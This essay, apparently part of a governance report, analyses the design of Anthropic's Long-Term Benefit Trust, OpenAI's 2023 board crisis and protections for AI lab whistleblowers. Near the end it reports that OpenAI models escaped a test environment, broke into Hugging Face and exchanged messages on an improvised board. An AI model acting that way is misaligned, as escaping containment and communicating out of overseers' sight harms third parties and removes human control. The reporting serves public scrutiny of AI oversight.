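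Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees then elected their own successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees served one-year terms so that their colleagues would regularly reconsider whether they should stay. But a yearly vote makes it as easy to drop a trustee who dissents as one who neglects the job. Debra Turner lost her seat on the Prebys foundation this way, when the directors she had sued declined to nominate her again.

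The trustees could ask the company for information and for resources, such as staff time. The company could protect its customers' secrets, and it could refuse a request if the expense or effort was clearly unreasonable and far outweighed the benefit to the Trust. It had to warn the trustees before taking certain steps that could transform the business. For example, from July 2024 it had to give them five days' notice before selling or transferring stock that carried half or more of the votes. According to loops, the certificate in force in October 2026 also required notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

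The trustees had five days' notice but no veto, so the board would still make the decision. In that time they could question the directors they had elected, and perhaps replace them. Those directors would probably listen to the trustees because they owed them their seats, so notice could be an adequate check. It would be a much weaker one in a year when the trustees had filled only one of their three seats.

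### Who could take the trustees to court

Morley and colleagues explain that the Trust's purpose matches the company's. The trustees must ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. A trustee who cared only about profit, or ignored it altogether, would violate that duty.

The company can enforce the duty, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. In 2023 neither Anthropic nor its lawyers disclosed the required stake or holding period. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, worried that stockholders could use this right to take over the Trust. He later reported that an independent person had reassured him that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules.

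The clause seems fairly narrow. If a trustee took a bribe to appoint a director, the company could go to court. But if the trustees appointed an honest and very cautious director whom the investors strongly disliked, they would probably not have broken any rule.

The clause also relies on people who have little reason to sue trustees for being too lax. Once the trustees have elected most of the company's directors, those directors decide whether the company sues the trustees. If the trustees never questioned a release, however worrying the test results, large stockholders could sue them for neglecting the mission, but a fund that had just made money from the release would be unlikely to do so. It would be much more likely to sue trustees who had cost it money.

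An attorney general might have fewer conflicts, but probably could not enforce the Trust. Attorneys general supervise charitable trusts, and Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*, a summary of Fried and Reiter's paper, classifies Anthropic's as a noncharitable purpose trust. Morley and colleagues cite section 3556 of Delaware's trust law as allowing the Trust's founding document to specify who may enforce it, and they name no public official among those who can.

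No court appears to have decided whether Anthropic's trust is charitable. One could argue that it is, whatever its founders call it, because its purpose is "the long-term benefit of humanity". But the trustees must also consider stockholders' returns, and a charitable trust generally can't exist partly for private profit. They also hold almost no property of value, so the state has no charitable fund to protect. An attorney general with a complaint about Anthropic would have a better chance under laws that apply to every company, such as those against fraud. Public officials had far more power over OpenAI's guardians than over Anthropic's because OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity.

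### The stockholders' override

Even when stockholders could not show that the trustees had broken a rule, a large enough majority could use the override, a failsafe clause, to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic announced the override in 2023 without giving percentages. In 2024 Stein-Perlman obtained the company's certificate of incorporation, a public document, from the State of Delaware, and found two ways for stockholders to approve changes to the parts that protect the Trust. Both became harder in November 2025.

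| Approval needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All voting stock, counted together | 75% | 85% |
| Or, counted by group: founders' voting common stock | more than half | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock (the first large investors) | more than half | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | more than half | 75% |

These figures exclude the Trust's own shares and non-voting stock. Anthropic's general counsel said in 2024 that Amazon and Google, two of its largest investors, held no voting shares, so neither could take part in an override.

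The override was easier than the 75% and 85% figures suggest. For example, if the founders had 40 votes, the Series A investors 20 and the other preferred stockholders 40, then counting by group, 53 of the 100 votes would have been enough until November 2025, provided they were spread across the groups in the right way. From then on, it would have taken 70.

Anthropic had also said that the required majorities would rise as the Trust's power phased in. In the certificate they rose only once, a full year after the trustees became entitled to elect most of the board, so the lower thresholds still applied during that year.

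But a change to these parts of the certificate also needed the support of at least 75% of the directors, or four on a board of five. When the trustees had filled only one seat, the other four directors could have supplied those votes. Once the trustees had filled three, at least two of the directors they had chosen would have had to vote to weaken the Trust.

All of this concerns the certificate. The Trust also has its own agreement, which Anthropic did not publish at the time. Morley and colleagues wrote that the same procedures applied to changing both documents, which suggests that the percentages were the same in both. But the stockholders' procedure they describe has no role for the directors, so it is unclear whether the directors' veto also protected the agreement. When loops read the certificate again in October 2026, after an amendment, it no longer gave other stockholders any way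 to override the Trust, so if they still had one, it had to be in the agreement.

### Was the Trust powerless?

Before he saw the certificate, Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders might never need to use the override, because trustees who know that stockholders can strip them of their power may avoid provoking them. He also thought the secrecy was a bad sign, since he could hardly imagine how publishing the agreement, or even just the percentages, would hurt Anthropic unless the terms were embarrassingly weak.

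The inference from secrecy was reasonable but not very strong, since private companies routinely keep their agreements with investors confidential. It weakened further when he read the certificate. He found no major flaw in it, though he wanted a corporate lawyer to check, and he found the absence of bad news slightly reassuring. He later thought, tentatively, that its thresholds were reasonable. But outsiders still could not assess the Trust without the agreement, as he had complained.

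The argument about threats is better, and even people who like the override accept it. Fried told Gioino that if investors strongly object to a plan, "I expect the guardians will back off". He thinks the arrangement is workable because of this. Fried and Reiter concede that the override also makes it more likely that Anthropic's guardians will do too little for the mission. They largely agree with Stein-Perlman about how the override works, but disagree with him about whether to worry more about reckless trustees or timid ones.

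But stockholders can make this threat only when enough of them agree, and they don't all want the same things. If the founders held more than 15% of the votes after November 2025 and all backed the trustees, the other stockholders could not have reached 85%, and the founders could also have blocked the vote by group. The founders could not have dismantled the Trust on their own either, because the investors could have stopped them. On these assumptions, the trustees could have resisted the founders or the investors, but not both at once.

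The Trust was therefore not "powerless" on paper. The trustees could choose directors, and divided stockholders could not undo their choices. But founders and investors might well unite over the most important decisions, such as whether to hold back a finished model while a rival takes the customers. If the founders believed the model was safe, the trustees would have had few allies.

Morley and colleagues had already given the designers' answer in 2023, which was that the Trust was a new kind of institution and the override would protect stockholders if the trustees misused it. Anthropic added that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. This is a good argument because no other remedy covers trustees who act lawfully but badly. For example, trustees could sincerely come to believe that every new model is too dangerous to sell, and fill the board with people who agree.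 They would have broken no rule that a court could easily enforce, and they would go on choosing their own successors. Nobody inside OpenAI could have done anything about a board like that.

This answer is a reason to let someone overrule the trustees, but not a reason to give that power to the stockholders. The stockholders do not have to show that the trustees have failed, or give any other reason, and cautious trustees may cost them money. In Denmark, a public agency with no shares in the company must approve changes to a foundation's charter. Anthropic could have required an independent person to confirm that the trustees had failed before the stockholders' vote took effect, but it would have had to find someone both sides trusted.

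By 2026 nobody outside Anthropic had seen the override tested, and most of the argument still depended on an agreement that outsiders could not read. On 22 October *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust's rules as undisclosed. Four days later, as it prepared to list its shares, Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with the securities regulator. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement among them.

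## November 2023: staff and investors reverse a board's decision

OpenAI's board, which nobody inside the company could remove, dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed the following Tuesday to take him back. Much of what outsiders know about those five days comes from sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026.

### The dismissal

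Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its six directors, had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. Several directors left for unrelated reasons during that time. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, with most of its screenshots supplied by Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported from the trial that the memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

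The three independent directors had complaints of their own. Two of them, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, according to court records examined by the technology news site GeekWire. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, Toner also found that Altman had told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to the GPT-4 model, when it had approved only one. Altman testified in 2026 that there had been misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

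On 16 November Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Murati that evening and Altman at noon the next day, and OpenAI (2023) published the decision at once. The board's one-sentence explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in doing their job. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as board chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard the news 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

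### Microsoft's offer and the staff letter

By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later confirmed in a deposition that the company had estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion. That would have matched the employees' pay and replaced the shares OpenAI had promised them but not yet handed over. Divided among about 770 employees, it comes to about $32 million each.

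OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would not survive without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner disagreed. In principle she was right, since the charity existed to benefit humanity, not to preserve the company, but this was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and savings depended on it. The directors also talked briefly with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's management. Sutskever opposed the idea, and the talks soon ended.

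On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was now trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. In a second statement, the board said Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its supervision of the company. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes the 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours that night. When Altman asked how the talks were going, Murati replied, "Directionally very bad." Nadella then announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues.

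On Monday, staff sent the board a letter in which they threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. According to Fan and Nguyen, the signatories also named two proposed new directors, including the technology executive Bret Taylor, and told the board that Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Murati's name came first, although her complaints had helped bring about Altman's dismissal. Sutskever also signed, four days after putting his name to the dismissal. He testified that he was afraid the company would fall apart, and called his change of side "a Hail Mary", meaning a last desperate attempt.

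On Tuesday Altman and three Microsoft executives discussed possible new directors by text message. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him.

The old directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman came back without board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events. He told the Microsoft executives that he disliked the terms but wanted to save the company. About a week later, Microsoft gained the right to attend board meetings and see confidential information, though not to vote, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to take non-voting, observer position on OpenAI's board* (2023).

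### Why the directors gave in

Legally, the board reversed its own decision. It had the right to dismiss Altman, and he could return only because the directors voted to let him. No court, attorney general or regulator overturned the dismissal. By early 2024, when Altman was already back at work, the federal securities regulator was examining his internal communications to see whether OpenAI had misled investors.

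The directors gave in because they could keep their legal control and still lose almost everything they were supposed to oversee. A company can replace one engineer who resigns, but if nearly all of them resign, the board is left with models that hardly anyone knows how to run or improve.

Employees can seldom make a convincing threat to quit together. Each would have to find another job, give up shares, and trust that the others would leave too. Microsoft's offer dealt with the first two problems, and a public list of signatures dealt with much of the third. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the supercomputers that the staff used, so they could have continued much the same research there.

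Under the 2019 investment agreement, Microsoft could block changes to OpenAI's structure, but it had no say over who was chief executive. Its leverage came from being able to hire OpenAI's staff. Nadella testified that he did not want to hire them, and that the worst outcome would have been for them to go to a competitor.

Other investors had financial leverage over the staff. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Employees of a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, so a sale like this may be their only chance for years to cash out. The buyers had not yet paid, and Altman's dismissal put the deal in doubt.

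The threat to leave was also hardest to resist for a director who cared about the mission. If the board held firm, the staff would build the same technology inside Microsoft, whose directors answer to ordinary shareholders. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she had signed the letter because she expected Microsoft to care less about safety and thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI together. A director who agreed with her could vote for Altman in good conscience. But if guardians always give way to this threat, they control the company only as far as its staff will let them.

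### The case for the staff

One reading of these events is that the staff corrected a board that had made a major decision badly and would not explain it. Much of the evidence for this comes from Sutskever. He still thought Altman should have gone, but according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he criticised his colleagues for rushing, being inexperienced and accepting poor legal advice.

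Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he had taken several of the accusations in his memo from Murati without checking them. One was that Altman had misled her about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. Sutskever had not spoken to the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and he did not know whether the review had taken place. In the memo he suggested other people the directors might want to interview, but he knew of no discussion among the directors about interviewing them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

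The directors then explained their decision to almost no one. Nadella testified that he never got a specific reason beyond the public statement. The staff received the same statement and a second one that added little, while the company went through three chief executives in three days. They had good reason to doubt that the board knew what it was doing.

But the staff had not seen the memo, so they could not judge whether Altman deserved to lose his job. They could judge only the directors' refusal to explain the firing, and they could reasonably have demanded an explanation without demanding his return. Murati could have given them part of that explanation. Toner testified that Murati had seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her own complaints had contributed to the decision. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she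 was the wind", meaning that her own stance could sway the outcome.

If Murati had defended the dismissal at Friday's staff meeting, the staff might well have split. A board can survive losing a third of the company's employees much more easily than losing nearly all of them. The directors had less than a day to persuade her because they had told her about the decision only the night before.

### The money at stake

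The other reading is that people with a large financial stake in OpenAI overrode guardians who had none. The three independent directors held no shares. Most of the employees who wanted them out owned shares, and a lucrative sale of those shares was weeks away. Microsoft had even more to lose. According to GeekWire, a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion.

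The former directors describe a campaign against them. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). In a December 2023 interview with The Wall Street Journal, summarised by Fortune (2023), Toner said the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman. The same month, Business Insider reported that some employees had felt pressure to sign the letter, and that few of them wanted to work for Microsoft.

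The messages about new directors are the clearest evidence of Microsoft's influence. According to GeekWire, Nadella objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. Neither joined the board, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he suggested, joined four months later. Nadella pointed out that Altman had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of his suggestions had a background in safety, he replied that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing, which is a natural aim for an investor but different from the board's charge to look after humanity.

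Evidence about the employees' motives is weaker. Sutskever voted for the dismissal even though he held shares, and he testified that he was not worried about losing their value. Campbell gave a non-financial reason for signing the letter. If Microsoft was going to replace their shares, employees did not need Altman's return to protect their wealth, though money from the pending sale would have reached them sooner. But Microsoft's offer also made it less risky to threaten to resign, so signing the letter shows little about how strongly an employee believed in the cause.

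Both readings are partly right. The board handled the dismissal badly, and the evidence for this is strong because much of it comes from a director who supported the decision. Nobody can show that most employees signed the letter for money, but it had such force because Microsoft, which had its own commercial interests, was ready to hire them all. A board that had better evidence and handled the dismissal well would have faced the same offer.

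### The WilmerHale review

The investigation that Altman had accepted was the closest thing to a hearing on his dismissal. In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Taylor and Summers oversaw the work. Altman had proposed both of them as directors, which raises doubts about the independence of an investigation into his own conduct. But Microsoft's president had warned Altman that Summers was too "mercurial" to be trusted with Altman's future, so Summers at least was not a safe choice for him. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt either man's independence.

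In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" and that its public statement had accurately described its reasons. It also concluded that the directors had moved too fast to make a full inquiry, had given important partners no warning and had not let Altman answer their concerns. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen the turmoil. The firm found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board declared its full confidence in him and gave him back his seat on the board.

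OpenAI did not publish the evidence or address each accusation. WilmerHale confirmed that the directors had lost trust in Altman, but readers of the summary could not tell whether he had misled the directors. The finding that his conduct did not mandate removal doesn't settle that question either. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, even if it could lawfully have kept him.

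WilmerHale also found that concerns about product safety had not prompted the decision. Toner had told The Wall Street Journal the same. But directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them cannot supervise safety either. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that no nonprofit board should accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove the facts.

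The public learned many of these details only from court records and testimony in 2025 and 2026. The directors who had made the accusations had left long before then, and the trial was about Musk's claims, not whether the directors had been right.

### A fast check without rules

The threat of mass resignation was a very quick check on guardians. Pennsylvania's attorney general took about two months to stop the Hershey sale, and Debra Turner spent six years winning the right to continue her suit against her fellow directors. OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back and most of the board replaced in five days. They did not need legal standing or a minimum shareholding, because almost anyone may resign.

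The reversal was fast partly because the staff and Microsoft had no procedure to follow. They did not have to establish what Altman had told the directors or whether it was true, whereas a judge would have asked both questions and heard both sides before changing anything. The directors could not appeal, and the review came after they had left.

The people who applied the pressure also owed no duty to the mission. Nadella testified that Microsoft's responsibility was to its own shareholders. Many employees may have cared deeply about the mission, but they were free to put their savings or their loyalty to Altman first. The same threat could remove reckless guardians or unusually careful ones, but it is probably more dangerous to the careful ones, since caution delays products and puts the value of everyone's shares at risk.

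Staff pressure also works only when most of the staff object to the same thing. If most of the staff in the invented case want to release the model despite the safety team's objections, and the guardians agree, nobody will organise a letter with 700 signatures opposing the release. The safety team could still resign, but the company could launch the model without them.

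## 2024 to 2026: staff who warn, resign or testify

OpenAI's staff influenced their board in November 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to leave. A single employee has much less leverage, but she may know something that nobody outside the company knows. For example, a researcher who tested a new model knows whether her managers left a bad result out of the safety report. A trustee, an attorney general or a shareholder will probably never hear about the omission unless she or a colleague reports it.

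An employee's warning has no effect until it reaches someone with the power to act on it, and employees will think hard before giving one if they could lose their jobs or savings.

### OpenAI's exit terms

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise itself. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

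Vox published the terms in mid-May. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then found his signature on company documents that allowed OpenAI to take equity back. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel anyone's equity and released them from their promise not to disparage the company, unless the promise was mutual. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements contained non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

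No other warning by lab staff has had such a quick and definite result, partly because the clause was nearly impossible to defend and OpenAI was competing for researchers who could read about it. The change also mattered for the guardians, because a director who wondered why safety researchers kept leaving could not previously have counted on a frank answer from those who had left.

### A letter, a complaint and a brief

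In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. The letter asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms, tolerate open criticism, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It also asked companies not to punish staff who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

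OpenAI answered that it had a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and an anonymous hotline, which the board had set up after the WilmerHale review. Both belonged to OpenAI, so neither met the request for an independent recipient. The request about confidential information was harder to grant, because an employee can be wrong about a danger and the details she publishes may help a rival or an attacker.

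One signatory, the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders, testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. He said that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, the kind of detail that companies rarely volunteer. Congress passed no law in response.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The complaint alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up government whistleblower rewards. A federal rule bars companies, including private ones, from obstructing people who want to report possible violations to the SEC. OpenAI said its policy protected lawful disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement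 terms. The SEC announced no penalty in the following year. The complaint also reached Senator Chuck Grassley, who questioned OpenAI about its agreements and introduced a federal whistleblower bill in May 2025.

In April 2025 twelve former employees asked the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to accept a friend-of-the-court brief, which lets outsiders inform a court without joining the case. They argued that OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control of its company would violate the mission, and said OpenAI had used that control to recruit staff. One of the twelve, Rosie Campbell, had also signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It credited its talks with civic leaders and two attorneys general, so the brief was probably not decisive. But the former employees could describe what OpenAI had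 told them about the nonprofit, and many of them would have risked their equity by doing so a year earlier.

### Coxon and Robinson resign

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced his post, in which he wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he gave up his equity to leave. That makes his warning harder to dismiss as advertising, as sceptics often do with warnings from the industry.

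Two senior colleagues publicly supported him and kept working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. According to Fortune (2026), he also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

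Neither company commented at first. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for more cautious development, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would propose a law to pause AI development. At the end of September, the heads of AI companies signed a non-binding safety pledge with President Trump, which Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, described as apparently hurried. Coxon's post doesn't fully explain these responses, because AI models had broken into other companies' systems that summer and the labs were already under pressure. The post mostly gave his judgement about the race rather than revealing hidden facts, so attorneys general and trustees had little to investigate.

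In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped write its Preparedness Framework, the policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. On 3 October he announced in The Atlantic that he had quit because OpenAI's culture was "broken". He wrote that the company released systems and then strengthened safeguards when problems appeared, but that such powerful technology needed the kind of care that nuclear plants and airlines take. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to (Reuters, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026).

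OpenAI conceded nothing in that statement. Robinson's complaint was also difficult to turn into a demand, because an attorney general can't order a company to change its culture as easily as to produce a document.

### Dismissals that staff call retaliation

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. A spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they broke company policy (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly given confidential company information to an outside AI safety organisation.

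The three published a letter to OpenAI's leaders the following week. They claimed that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputes (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). They also warned that the dismissals could have a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

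Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and why. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, since some of those secrets would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) points out that for now the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. If a lab can also dismiss anyone who consults an outside expert, its staff have to trust the lab's judgement of what is worth reporting.

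OpenAI had faced a similar accusation in January, when it dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff will decide for themselves whether it was.

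### Whom California's law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Most of it concerns what AI companies must publish and report, but it also protects whistleblowing employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In the invented case, the researcher who ran the biology tests would qualify, but an engineer who built the model and happened to see the results probably would not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had reduced the range of employees covered and weakened other safeguards.

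The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the act lists, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

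Help with dangerous biology could meet this definition, even if it appeared in only one test out of fifty. A product that harmed many children one at a time probably would not. The executive dismissed in January might therefore have had no protection under this part of the act, even if she had been right about everything.

SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, to someone with authority over the employee, and to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or outside safety organisations. If the three OpenAI researchers did share information with such an organisation, this part of the act would probably not have protected them, though it might have if they had sent the same documents to the attorney general. The 2024 letter had asked for an independent expert body to receive warnings, but the act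 does not include one.

A company with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for covered employees to report anonymously, and must update the employee every month on how it is handling the report. The company may still be able to guess who made a report if only a few people ran the test in question and one of them had already complained about it.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This partly solves the problem of proof that Sayidali and colleagues describe. California's older whistleblower law, which uses a similar test, covers employees in any job, but only if they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law.

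The attorney general must publish anonymised summaries of the reports from January 2027, so during the act's first year outsiders could not tell whether anyone had used it.

### Washington and Brussels

Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report a violation of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. The danger would not have to threaten 50 lives. A worker could complain to the Labor Department and later go to federal court, and an employer could not force the dispute into arbitration. Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues called for broader protections, and it does not appear to have passed it by December.

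Anthropic's stock market listing makes it subject to another federal law, which bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. If Anthropic told investors that it had tested a model thoroughly, an employee who knew that it had skipped half the tests could report this as possible fraud, whether or not the model was dangerous. The law would not protect her if the company had described its tests accurately and she just thought them inadequate.

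From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower rules to violations of the act. Those rules protect former workers and contractors as well as employees. People may report directly to a public authority, and may go public if the authority does nothing or the danger is imminent. The European Commission opened an anonymous reporting tool for the act in November 2025. A researcher in San Francisco can send it a report, but if her employer then dismissed her, she would have trouble using a European country's employment law to get her job back.

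### Whether a warning reaches the guardians

SB 53 requires large AI companies to share anonymous reports, and their responses, with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. Because OpenAI's two boards largely overlap, a report would reach most of its guardians, probably including Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC. The delay is a bigger problem, because if the biology tester in the invented case filed a report on the day the directors approved the launch, the model could be on sale for weeks before the next quarterly summary.

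An employee could write to Kolter directly, and his committee could halt the release. But it is unclear whether SB 53 would protect her, because he is not her employer. She would have to argue that the committee's power to stop her project gives it authority over her.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. An OpenAI team had noticed AI agents exchanging messages on an improvised board as early as May, but did not understand at the time what this meant. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about earlier failures to contain the models. It also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had its own staff to help oversee the company, so a warning sent to it may go unaddressed.

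At Anthropic, the quarterly reports go to the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of them, but SB 53 does not require the company to show the reports to the trustees. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this either. Under that version, staff could anonymously report a breach to the officer in charge of the policy, or to board members if the complaint was about that officer.

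An employee who wants to report the guardians themselves has even less protection. SB 53 partly addresses this by keeping the quarterly reports from any director she has accused of wrongdoing. But if she accuses the whole board of ignoring her warnings, no director is left to receive the complaint. At OpenAI she could still go to the attorney general, who supervises the charity, and California's older law would protect her if she reasonably believed the directors had broken a law.

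An Anthropic employee might instead suspect that a trustee was being lenient with the company in the hope of getting a job there. This is not a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and it may not violate any statute. The attorney general probably can't enforce the Trust. The directors could, but the trustees chose most of them, so the employee might reasonably conclude that saying nothing was safer.

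### Staying or leaving

A week after OpenAI confirmed the dismissals, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of modern AI, told lab employees who put safety first to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicted with making the next model easier to ship. He did not expect sufficient regulation in time. He had played down his colleagues' warnings for years and knew how easily people deceive themselves about work they love. Coxon had described staff who saw a decent chance of disaster but thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

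Bengio has an interest in the matter, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit AI developer that wants to hire researchers who leave. He may still be right, and those researchers do need somewhere to work.

He concedes that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public. What they know soon goes out of date after they leave. Coxon can describe what Anthropic was doing in September 2026 but not what it did in November, and he can no longer use the company's anonymous channel. Departures can also weaken the colleagues who remain. According to The Next Web, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 after both leaders left, and its AGI Readiness team that October when its leader left. If the most worried employees keep leaving, a future staff letter to the board will come from people who worry less.

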